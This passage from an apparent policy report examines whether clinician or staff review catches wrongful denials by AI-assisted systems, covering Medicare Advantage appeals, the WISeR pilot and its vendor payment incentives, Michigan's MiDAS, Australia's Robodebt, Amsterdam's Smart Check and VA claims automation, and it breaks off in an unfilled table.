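Agencies already count appeals, so the overturn rate (the share of appealed decisions that are reversed) takes almost no extra work to calculate. But appealed decisions are not a random sample of all decisions, because people choose whether to appeal.

The best-known figures come from Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. These insurers often require prior authorization, which means they pay for a treatment only if they approved it in advance. In 2024 they denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those appealed.

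Multiplying the two figures shows that insurers reversed about 9 percent of all denials on appeal. They upheld another 2 percent, and the other 88.5 percent were never appealed. The share of denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from about 9 percent, if every unappealed denial was right, to about 98 percent, if every one was wrong. The appeals data cannot narrow that range without an assumption about the people who did not appeal.

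Even the 9 percent figure requires careful interpretation. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a denial because the original request lacked a document, in which case the reviewer would have made a reasonable decision on the file she had.

An agency cannot use an insurer's overturn rate on appeal to work out how many of its other denials were wrong, because the appealed cases may not be typical. If people appeal their strongest cases, the rate exaggerates how many denials are wrong. But a patient with a strong case may be too ill to appeal, or have a doctor with no staff to do the paperwork. Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6 percent of denials, and those might be expected to be unusually strong cases, yet Kaiser had the lowest overturn rate, at 51.0 percent. Centene had the highest, at 95.5 percent. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, which may explain part of the gap.

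The appeal process also affects the overturn rate. In 2025, large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 percent of the non-urgent denials that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The figure was 47 percent in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43 percent in the federally run marketplace for individual insurance. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in the other two markets. The federal health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to look harder at the first appeal. If so, a higher overturn rate might mean that insurers review appeals more carefully, not that they make more mistakes in their initial denials.

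The fall from 80.7 to 67 percent does not show that denials improved, because the newer figure covers only six large insurers and leaves out urgent requests. It also can't be used to update the 9 percent, because the new rules require insurers to publish percentages but not the number of appeals. An insurer that reports overturning 0 percent of appeals does not have to disclose whether it received any.

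Reviewing a small random sample of denials that nobody appealed would provide much of the information that the roughly 470,000 appeals filed in 2024 cannot. Suppose independent clinicians reviewed 200 of these denials with the full medical records and found 30 wrong. The insurers could then estimate that 10 to 20 percent of all unappealed denials were wrong, or between 360,000 and 730,000 requests a year.

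## Does a clinician's sign-off prevent wrongful denials in Medicare?

Medicare insures Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the federal government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, and until recently it seldom required them to get approval first. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to provide the coverage, and they often require this approval, called prior authorization. In 2023, these insurers made close to two prior authorization decisions per member, compared with about one for every hundred people in traditional Medicare, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry.

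In both Medicare Advantage and the new AI pilot in traditional Medicare, software may help process a request, but a clinician must review any refusal on medical grounds. A doctor or nurse is better trained than Ray Dolan's adjuster to see why a note of Dolan's earlier recovery undermines the case for refusing his operation. She still needs time to find the note and an employer who will let her act on it.

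### What the rules require of the clinician

The federal regulations for Medicare Advantage do not mention AI, but they require insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, explained that an insurer may use an algorithm to assist these decisions, but breaks the rule if the algorithm bases them on a larger data set instead of the patient's own records. For example, an insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need nursing home care, but it must reassess the patient before ending that care.

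Several states, including California and Arizona, have passed their own laws. Roughly half the states have adopted a model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, an organization of state regulators.

| Rule | Who must review a medical denial | What the reviewer must do | Limits on software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage regulations (42 CFR 422.101 and 422.566) | A physician or other health professional with suitable expertise | Consider the patient's history, her doctors' recommendations and the clinical notes | None by name, but CMS guidance applies the rule to algorithms |
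| California SB 1120, from January 2025 | A licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | Consider the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and her individual circumstances | Software may not deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds, or rely solely on group data |
| Arizona HB 2175, from July 2026 | The insurer's medical director | Review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment | The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source |
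| Commissioners' model bulletin, December 2023 | Nobody in particular | No specific duty | Insurers should govern and test AI under a written programme |

Of these rules, California's law restricts the software most, and it requires insurers to review the software's performance and outcomes periodically. Arizona's law is more specific about how the doctor should decide, and the word "individually" would rule out the batches that former Cigna employees described. Its ban on relying "solely" on another source is weaker than it sounds, because a medical director who reads a recommendation, glances at one page of the records and signs has arguably relied on two sources.

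The model bulletin covers all kinds of insurance, not only health. It advises insurers to match their controls to the possible harm and to how much people are involved in the final decision. An insurer could follow it and still let software deny claims, unless another law prevented that.

A failed Florida bill would have required more of the reviewer than any of these rules. Before denying a claim, a qualified person would have had to analyse it independently of any AI system and review the accuracy of the system's output. A New Jersey bill on AI in insurance decisions is still pending.

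The California and Arizona laws do little for people on Medicare and mainly protect people whose private insurance the state regulates. Federal law displaces nearly all state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, apart from licensing and solvency rules, and states do not regulate traditional Medicare. Neither the federal rule nor the two states' laws set a minimum time for review or require insurers to find out how many wrongful denials their clinicians catch.

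### The nH Predict lawsuit

A clinician can satisfy these rules on paper and still have little freedom to disagree. Plaintiffs allege this in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

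The plaintiffs allege that an algorithm called nH Predict determined when the patient's coverage ended. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built the tool, which compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

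One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the company applied the target to a case manager's average, someone with 50 patients and 1,000 predicted days in total could have allowed only 10 extra days across all of them, and one slow recovery might have used all 10. A case manager under such a target has the kind of role conflict that Sterz and colleagues describe.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The company has said that the tool helps staff tell families and care providers what assistance a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

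Press reports often repeat the plaintiffs' claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. The plaintiffs base this on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but they also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and we wouldn't know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Federal investigators' figures, reported by HEALTH CARE un-covered, also make it hard to blame the tool in particular. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the appealed denials that naviHealth had processed, compared with about 95 percent of appealed nursing-home denials in general.

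In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let two proceed, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court can examine whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether each denial was medically right. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding that software made the decisions.

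The court then ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on how nH Predict works, how the company oversees AI and whether it designed the tool "to supplant physician decision-making", according to National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026). The company must also hand over material on staff training and government investigations. But the court refused the request for documents about employees' incentives to use nH Predict, which might have shown most directly whether staff felt free to depart from its predictions.

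As of late 2026, none of these documents appears to be public, and no court appears to have decided who or what ended Lokken's coverage. The 1 percent target is the most specific evidence of pressure so far, but it does not show how many patients lost care they needed because of it.

### How the WISeR pilot handles a request

CMS has meanwhile brought AI-assisted prior authorization into traditional Medicare through a six-year pilot, which began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 kinds of service, including spinal steroid injections, skin substitutes for wounds and kyphoplasty (a repair of fractured vertebrae). In each state, one technology company (the vendor) assesses the requests.

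Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), a doctor who wants to give a treatment included in the model can send the patient's records to the vendor. The vendor's software may approve the request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. In PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, a CMS spokesperson describes all AI decisions as subject to clinician oversight. That can't mean a clinician reads each one, since approvals don't require a clinician.

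New Zealand's accident insurer has a similar arrangement, in which staff receive the claims that its system cannot approve, with no recommendation to refuse them. CMS has not made clear what a WISeR clinician sees when a request fails the automatic check. She might receive only the records or a list of reasons to refuse. A list would be more likely to anchor her judgment. CMS also describes her job in two slightly different ways. On its website, CMS promises that clinicians will "determine" recommendations for non-payment, but in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* they review a request "to confirm" that it does not meet the coverage criteria.

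After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as he likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician (peer-to-peer review). He can formally appeal only if he treats the patient anyway, bills Medicare and has the bill rejected. If he expects a rejection, he must warn the patient before treatment that she may have to pay. A patient who cannot risk the cost therefore never reaches the appeal stage, even if her case is strong.

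A doctor can also skip prior authorization, but then a clinician working for the same vendor reviews the claim after the treatment and before Medicare pays.

### What a refusal is worth to a vendor

CMS pays vendors a share of the money that Medicare saves when they refuse a request. They receive nothing for an approval. For a refusal before treatment, the calculation is roughly

payment = average cost of the treatment × (1 − discount) × vendor's share × quality adjustment

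The discount reflects denials that Medicare's ordinary contractors would have made anyway. If they used to deny 3 percent of claims for a treatment on medical grounds, CMS subtracts 3 percent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that has sued CMS for records of the pilot, put the vendor's share at up to 20 percent. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, a later article from HEALTH CARE un-covered, puts it at up to 25 percent.

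For a treatment that costs $5,000 on average, a 3 percent discount leaves $4,850, and the vendor's 20 percent share for refusing it is $970. The quality adjustment depends on the vendor's accuracy and punctuality. CMS calls it critical to limiting bad incentives, but low scores cut payments by only 5 to 10 percent, according to the agency's reporting guide, which EFF obtained. The vendor with the worst scores would still earn $873 for this refusal.

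The cut applies to all of a vendor's refusals, so a vendor with 10,000 would lose $970,000. But it could earn that back with about 1,110 more refusals, right or wrong, as long as nobody got them reversed. The quality adjustment might therefore deter a vendor from adding a few hundred wrong refusals, but not a few thousand.

CMS has other ways to discourage wrong refusals. It withholds or takes back the vendor's payment if the vendor approves a resubmitted request or the doctor wins an appeal. It pays only once per patient for the same service, however many times the vendor refuses, and the vendor pays for every new review. CMS also audits decisions, and can stop a vendor's payments or remove it from the pilot. Most of these measures work well when a doctor persists, but if the doctor or patient gives up, the vendor keeps the money unless an audit finds the mistake. HEALTH CARE un-covered,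 citing the released documents, reports that CMS's own actuary warned that vendors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

This incentive applies to the company, and whether it affects the clinician depends on how the company manages her. Nothing published so far describes the targets or pay of WISeR clinicians. According to a letter to CMS on the Senate Finance Committee (2025) website, earlier AI tools increased denials even with humans in the loop, partly because of the reviewers' incentives. The alleged naviHealth target is an example of how a company could pass its incentives on to staff.

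### What the released records show

EFF released about 1,000 pages in September 2026. They cover mainly the months around the launch, when little was working as planned.

About a month before the pilot started, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, told CMS that its software would be incomplete and not fully tested. CMS had refused to delay, so the company said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. The pilot's rules allowed this because only denials need a clinician's sign-off. But Ohio doctors still complained in March of waiting weeks for an answer or for the tracking number they need to get paid.

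Elsewhere, refusals were common. Two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* reports that only 47 percent of one contractor's decisions in Washington, the state Virtix handles, were approvals.

A low approval rate does not by itself mean the refusals were wrong. CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, and a doctor's office new to the process may leave out a required document. EFF compares WISeR with Medicare Advantage, where insurers approve about 92 percent of requests, but that figure covers many kinds of care that CMS had no particular reason to suspect of overuse.

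Reading 20,000 refusals carefully would take roughly 6,700 hours at 20 minutes each, the time assumed earlier. To finish in three months, two vendors would need about 13 full-time clinicians between them, each working 40 hours a week. They would need more to read the requests that clinicians approved, answer resubmissions and talk to doctors. The vendors' actual staffing is not public, so the time their clinicians had for each refusal is unknown.

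CMS's target is for vendors to answer requests within 72 hours, but they missed it in a significant number of cases. One request went unanswered for 83 days. CMS ordered Virtix to produce a corrective action plan, and in the first three months it questioned at least four of the six vendors or demanded plans from them, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Doctors wrote of patients crying in pain while they waited. A clinician's signature on the eventual decision does not prevent this harm, and requiring clinicians to review every refusal may lengthen the wait if a vendor has too few of them.

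EFF has since published more records. As of December, its case page listed the vendors' agreements with CMS, the actuary's estimates, vendors' replies to CMS's complaints, and applications from 66 companies. EFF had also requested any tests of the vendors' software for accuracy, bias or invented information, but the page listed no such tests.

### Do the clinicians ever disagree with the software?

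Neither CMS nor any vendor appears to have published how often clinicians approve a request that the software did not. CMS's list of figures that vendors may have to report includes approvals, refusals, response times and reversals after resubmission, but no comparison between the software's output and the clinician's decision. Healthcare Dive reports that members of Congress have asked how many refusals vendors overturn after peer-to-peer review. That number would be useful, but it would measure how often a doctor's objection changes a refusal that a clinician has already signed.

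Two figures from Texas may provide the missing override rate. Healthcare Dive reports that EFF's lawsuit, citing The Washington Post, puts the pilot's approval rate there at 62 percent initially and 84 percent after human review. If the software made the initial approvals, clinicians then approved 22 of the remaining 38 requests in every 100, so human review prevented 58 percent of the possible refusals.

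But HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* describes the 62 percent as requests approved on the doctor's first try. Under CMS's rules, a clinician should have reviewed all of the other 38 percent before the vendor refused them. The vendor would then have reversed its refusals of 22 percent of all requests, perhaps because the doctor sent better records or because the first reviewer had been careless. So the same two figures could mean that clinicians approved most of the doubtful requests, or that they signed many refusals that were later reversed.

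Individual cases provide more direct evidence, though not much of it. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, an Oklahoma radiologist, James Webb, says he documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the vendor, Humata Health, refused the operation because of numbness. An Arizona doctor recalls a refusal on the grounds that his patient was not eligible for mid-back procedures, when the patient needed a neck injection. Doctors suspect that AI garbled or invented the details. Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata, said he had not heard of any such errors.

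If the doctors' accounts are accurate, the final check failed, whether software or a person made these mistakes. A clinician who compared the refusal with the records should have noticed that they disagreed about numbness. The reviewing clinician either did not open the records or missed a fact that appeared in them four times. This is the same kind of error as the missing recovery note in Dolan's chronology, but it was easier to catch because the records contradicted a statement in the refusal. Two accounts are too few to show how often this happens, and reporters rarely hear about refusals that a clinician stopped.

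Friese also said that the software immediately approves 88 percent of cases where the clinical data supports approval, which leaves the other 12 percent to human reviewers. If that is right, then out of 10,000 such requests, 1,200 patients would depend on a clinician to notice that they qualified. If clinicians missed one in five, 240 patients would be wrongly denied despite a clinician's sign-off.

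### Wasteful care or needed care?

CMS has good reasons to want more checks on these treatments. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so doctors and suppliers can earn more by providing care that patients do not need. Medicare's average spending per service on skin substitutes, for example, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Unnecessary surgery can also injure people, so a correct refusal may protect a patient as well as public money.

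To limit harm from delay, CMS excluded emergency care, inpatient-only treatments and services where waiting would put patients at substantial risk. It has also planned to exempt doctors whose requests are approved at least 90 percent of the time. Abe Sutton, who leads the CMS office in charge of the pilot, said in a statement that it aims "to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care", CBS News reports.

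The pilot has coincided with less treatment. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country, using records from more than 2,198 hospitals and 49,300 clinics. Between 2024–2025 and the first half of 2026, spinal steroid injections in the pilot states fell by 15.0 percent and the other targeted services by 19.5 percent, after subtracting the change elsewhere, according to HealthDay's (2026) summary of their October letter in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

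TechTarget reports that Neprash and Barnett found no significant change in services that did not yet need approval. This makes it less likely that something else, such as a general shortage of appointments, caused the drop. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, funded the study.

A fall in treatment is consistent with both CMS's view that the pilot stops wasteful care and its critics' view that it stops needed care. Neprash said the researchers cannot yet tell which explains the drop. Part of it may also come from patients who were never refused. Some doctors may have stopped offering a treatment to avoid filling in the forms, and some patients may have had their injections late. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma farmer who used to drive two and a half hours for his injections, told reporters he might go to Kansas, which is outside the pilot, to avoid the process. If he does, Oklahoma's figures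 will include one fewer patient even though he is still being treated.

The results could also understate the pilot's full effect, because the study counts Ohio as a pilot state throughout, even though Innovaccer planned to approve everything there at first.

CMS's plans to monitor patients afterwards could help settle whether the missing injections were needed. If most were unnecessary, the patients who went without should not need noticeably more surgery, painkillers or emergency visits than similar patients elsewhere. Independent doctors could also review the records of patients whose treatment the vendors refused.

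The pilot's results will not apply equally to prior authorization, AI and human review. The evidence is strongest for prior authorization, which CMS had already required for a few outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and the removal of varicose veins. Medicare spent $51 million on these procedures in the last six months of 2019 and $35 million in the same months of 2023, and CMS credits prior authorization with part of the fall. When CMS introduced prior authorization for regular non-emergency ambulance trips, an evaluation found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. This is some evidence that a payer can refuse such trips without obvious harm, but the evaluation tested the approval requirement, not WISeR's technology.

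CMS calls the evidence on the technology "nascent". In one pilot it cites, a Massachusetts insurer processed 88 percent of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time, but that figure measures speed, not accuracy. In another, a machine learning model's recommendations on spinal surgery closely matched those of a group of physicians. A model can agree with doctors on most cases and still make the kind of mistake Webb describes. CMS cites no study of whether clinicians who review a computer's refusals catch the wrong ones, although it relies on them to do so in every case.

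WISeR's design will make it hard to learn from outcomes alone whether clinician review prevents wrongful denials. All six states received prior authorization, AI and clinician review at the same time, and each state has a different vendor. If Texas does better than Washington, the reason could be the software, the clinicians, the local doctors or the paperwork. CMS nevertheless plans to expand the pilot. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions, and many patients who need these services could not safely wait for a second reviewer to correct the first.

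## What have human checks caught in benefits agencies?

Inspectors, agencies and a public inquiry have re-examined thousands of benefit decisions made with the help of software. Nobody appears to have published a similar re-examination of Medicare's pilot, so benefits agencies offer better evidence of what reviewers catch and miss.

Reviewers can catch errors that are visible in the file, but they may miss errors built into the data or the rule that the software applies to every case. Ray Dolan's adjuster could learn from his medical records that he had recovered from his earlier back complaint. But suppose the pool's software treats any back complaint in the past ten years as proof that an injury is old, when the legal test is whether the accident made it worse. The adjuster would find the complaint in the records and agree with the refusal. Even if she realised that the rule was wrong and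 approved Dolan's operation, the software would go on recommending refusal for everyone else with an old complaint.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide whether claimants had committed fraud, often with no human check. It flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965 (93 percent) were not fraudulent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). A press report in the AI Incident Database describes these as cases the computer had decided.

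A document on the Maryland General Assembly website gives a different count, with 85 percent of 40,195 fully automated findings wrong. It also reports that the accused faced a penalty of four times the amount of the alleged fraud, and that the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

One claimant, named Martin in Northern Express (2025), had a part-time job that paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment to report her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. MiDAS treated the difference as fraud, and she needed a year and a half to clear her name. Anyone could have found the error in her file by adding up the two weeks. If she reported $100 and $100 and her employer reported $140 and $60, for example, both totals would be $200.

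After August 2015, only trained staff at the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency could make a finding of fraud. The agency then began re-examining about 28,000 older findings in which staff had had some involvement. By May 2017 it had checked 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

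Staff approved thousands of wrong accusations, which suggests that their review had serious limits. But the figures don't measure how well staff reviewed cases, because they cover only findings of fraud and leave out anyone staff cleared. Suppose MiDAS flagged 1,000 people for staff review and 930 were innocent, the same share as in the fully automated cases. For 47.5 percent of the remaining findings to be wrong, staff must have cleared about 867 of the 930 innocent people, which would be excellent review.

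The agency may instead have given staff a different kind of case, such as cases where the claimant had answered its questions. If only 475 of those 1,000 people were innocent, staff could have produced the same 47.5 percent without clearing anyone. To tell these possibilities apart, the agency would need to know how many flagged people its staff cleared, or to have assigned cases to staff at random.

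The most common reason for reversal, in 72 percent of the reversed cases (roughly 4,900), was that the agency had originally averaged an employer's quarterly wage report across its weeks. For example, a cook might earn $1,300 a week for five weeks, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. Her employer would correctly report $6,500. Spread over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so she would appear to have hidden $500 in each of the eight weeks when she truthfully reported no pay.

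An official reviewing the cook's file would find an accurate wage total that seemed to contradict her weekly reports. The official would have to ask her employer which weeks she had worked to learn that she was honest. The official could do this for one claimant, but the same false contradiction would appear in the file of anyone who had worked for only part of a quarter.

### Averaged income in Australia

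Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake over longer periods. The Department of Human Services divided a person's income for the tax year by 26 to estimate their earnings each fortnight, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. If the estimate was higher than the income the person had reported, the system could raise a debt. The method assumes steady earnings all year. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme points out that steady earnings are especially unlikely for students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

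For years before Robodebt, the department compared tax and benefit records, and compliance officers investigated mismatches. They checked about 20,000 files a year, chosen for the size of the discrepancy and the likelihood of an overpayment. Robodebt in effect shifted this work to recipients, who had to enter their old pay details online or get records from former employers. If they did not, the system could rely on their average pay, as BTW Media explains.

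This allowed a large increase in volume. About 526,000 people received debt notices. Averaged over the five years from 2015 to 2019, that is more than 100,000 a year, at least five times the number of files officers used to check each year.

The department later gave staff a bigger role, but it kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. More staff could do little about an error in the formula, especially without better evidence. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the department also hired short-term employees who lacked the necessary expertise, and the Royal Commission received evidence that the department refused to review debts without payslips or bank statements. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt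 Royal Commission* (2024). Officers who required these documents could therefore help only people who had kept, or could still obtain, records that might be several years old.

Some officials had noticed the legal problem before the scheme began. In January and February 2015 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, repeatedly told the Department of Human Services that the law would have to change. The minister's written approval to develop the proposal mentioned that the law might need to change. Yet the version that went to the cabinet did not disclose that the department would use averaging to decide what people were entitled to, and the Royal Commission found it misleading, according to Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. The officials had caught an error that affected every averaged debt without opening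 a single claimant's file. Their warning failed because the document on which ministers based their decision omitted it.

Commissioner Catherine Holmes called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The government had already decided in 2020 to reduce to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Otherwise, officers would have had to find and correct those debts one file at a time.

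### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

The Amsterdam city government tried to find and remove built-in errors in its Smart Check system before it affected anyone. Smart Check scored social assistance applications by how likely they were to need further investigation. The developers trained it on past applications using 15 data points, and the city tested it for bias by characteristics such as age, nationality and country of birth. An employee of the enforcement department checked the applications it flagged, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register.

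The city chose a model called an explainable boosting machine, according to The Digital Speaker's blog post *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. Such a model mostly adds up a separate contribution from each piece of data, so a person can see what raised a particular score. An early version flagged migrants and men too often. In response, the developers reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others.

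The city then tried Smart Check on real applications. According to the blog post, the system was still biased, but now against Dutch nationals and women. The Rainforest Journalism Fund also reports that bias against women remained in the pilot and led the city to scrap the system. According to an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw on the Pulitzer Center website, the city had concluded that Smart Check was neither fair nor effective enough.

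The employees who checked flagged applications could clear honest applicants, but doing so would not have corrected the bias. Suppose a system flags 15 of every 100 honest women and 10 of every 100 honest men. If employees clear all 25, no one loses money unfairly, but honest women still face 50 percent more needless investigations than honest men. Someone has to compare the groups to find this, as the city did, because no single file contains evidence of it, even with a clear explanation of the model's score.

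The investigators' summaries do not give the number of flagged applicants whom employees cleared. If the number was high, the employees were catching the model's mistakes but also spending much of their time on them. Amsterdam is therefore better evidence for testing a system on a small scale than for individual review. The city found the problem during a pilot and stopped, while Robodebt continued for about three years after heavy public criticism.

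### Summary sheets for veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid over $195 billion in disability compensation in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO, the congressional watchdog. In December 2021 it introduced Automated Decision Support, a tool that searches a veteran's records and compiles a summary sheet. The tool can also order a medical examination if it finds too little evidence. An employee called a rater then decides the claim. VA told Congress in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim, FedScoop reports. A rater may know the case only from its file, unlike a referee in Nevada, who has attended the hearing.

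In *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), the VA Office of Inspector General examined 60 of the first claims to use the tool, all from veterans seeking a higher rating for high blood pressure. The summary sheets had errors or omissions in 28 cases, and raters made the wrong decision in 16. One sheet listed oxygen levels as blood pressure and included a blood pressure reading dated 1902 for a veteran born in 1959.

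A more damaging error was harder to spot. One veteran's sheet listed two blood pressure readings, one of them high enough for an increase. It omitted a third reading in his records from the same day, which was too low. Raters are supposed to go by the most common level, and two of the three readings did not support an increase, but this rater apparently looked only at the sheet and granted one. Like the missing note in Dolan's chronology, the error was visible in the file, but this one favoured the claimant.

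Every sheet included a warning that raters must also check other records. Raters told the inspectors there was still a risk of relying on the sheet alone, but the inspectors did not measure how often this happened. They blamed the 16 wrong decisions mainly on VA's guidance to the project's raters, which differed from VA's own manual on how to identify the usual blood pressure and when a veteran needed an examination. A rater who read every page and followed the guidance could therefore still get the claim wrong.

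Reviewers also disagreed about how bad the sheets were. VA's quality reviewers reported 100 percent accuracy, including for sheets that the inspector general found deficient. A contractor later found problems with every sheet it examined. VA managers admitted that the quality reviewers might have been the wrong people to check the sheets because they were not experts in automation. An agency relying only on its internal figure would have believed that raters had no errors to catch.

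VA replied that the claims came from a prototype that it had since improved, Fox News reports. It is also unclear whether raters would have done better without the tool. Military Times' *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment* (2026) reports that inspectors estimated that staff had made at least one error in 38 percent of decisions about painful scars. VA objected that most of those errors were technical and did not change a payment. Scars and blood pressure are too different to compare directly, but the result is a reason not to treat unaided staff decisions as a gold standard.

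The latest evidence covers many more conditions. Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, reports employees' complaints that the tool makes mistakes that delay or deny benefits. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* gives figures from the same investigation. Veterans who disagree with a decision can request a higher-level review by a more senior employee. These reviewers sent back about 23 percent of decisions in the 2021 fiscal year, just before the tool was introduced, and 35 percent in 2026. The errors that VA recorded in gathering evidence rose from 66,000 to 329,000 a year.

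VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors. It attributes the increase to a fourfold rise in requests for higher-level review, which probably explains most of the growth in the number of errors. That rise does not explain why reviewers now send back a larger share of the decisions they see. The cause may be the tool, harder claims, stricter reviewers or a change in who appeals. VA's published figures do not separate the tool's mistakes from those of its staff. To settle the question, VA would have to compare similar claims decided with and without the tool.

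Higher-level review catches many errors, and another form of appeal catches some too. In a 2025 case, VA had refused a veteran's asthma claim without an examination. An appeals judge found significant discrepancies between an automated summary and the veteran's service treatment records, and sent the claim back. But veterans who do not appeal get no such check, and VA plans to expand its use of the tool that produces these summaries to 90 percent of all claims by the end of 2027.

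### Faults in the rules

VA lets software decide some claims from veterans' survivors. If a claim meets all the programmed conditions, the system can grant a monthly death benefit and write the letter with no human involvement. Claims it cannot grant go to staff, much as they do at New Zealand's accident insurer.

The VA Office of Inspector General estimated in its *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) that the system made 8,100 such grants in the year to August 2024. It found that the evidence supported most of them, but at least 2 percent led to a wrong payment, and nearly all of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural fault. For example, most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, although federal law requires a summary of everything VA considered.

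An analyst at VA noticed this in April 2020 and reported it as a defect. Managers closed the report the same month without changing the system, and the fault was still there more than five years later. When every letter contains the same fault, an attentive person can find it by reading one, and thousands of further checks would add little unless someone then changed the program. Quality reviewers were unlikely to report the fault again, because their checklist for automated claims covered whether the system had decided correctly but left out most of the legal requirements for the letter. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's website, by July 2026 VA had satisfied the office's recommendation to revise the checklist, but the recommendation to fix the automation was still open.

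Another fault affected some of the most severely disabled veterans. VA required staff to use a calculator to work out extra compensation for conditions such as blindness or the loss of limbs, and offered two versions. The newer one gave wrong results for various combinations of disabilities. It showed no extra payment for a veteran with almost no sight in either eye, an error that would have cost him $1,153.65 a month. The older version gave the correct answer in every case the inspectors tested, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *VBA's Special Monthly Compensation Calculator in the Veterans Benefits Management System* (2025).

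Staff who knew the rules could have caught these errors, and most of the affected claims needed a second signature. The inspector general could not tell how often staff had relied on the wrong result. Entering the same disabilities into both calculators would have been a quicker check. The inspector general received a complaint listing several faulty combinations in November 2023, and in October 2024 VA told staff to stop using the newer calculator.

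### Fifty thousand overrides

The best evidence of benefits staff correcting software also comes from VA. Its claims system suggests disability ratings and payment dates, and warns staff when a decision seems to break a rule. Staff can override these rules-based tools if they give a reason. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA’s Process for System Overrides* (2026) checked a sample of overrides from six months of 2024 against the claims files and the law. The table shows the results.

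| What staff overrode | Estimated overrides | Sample | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
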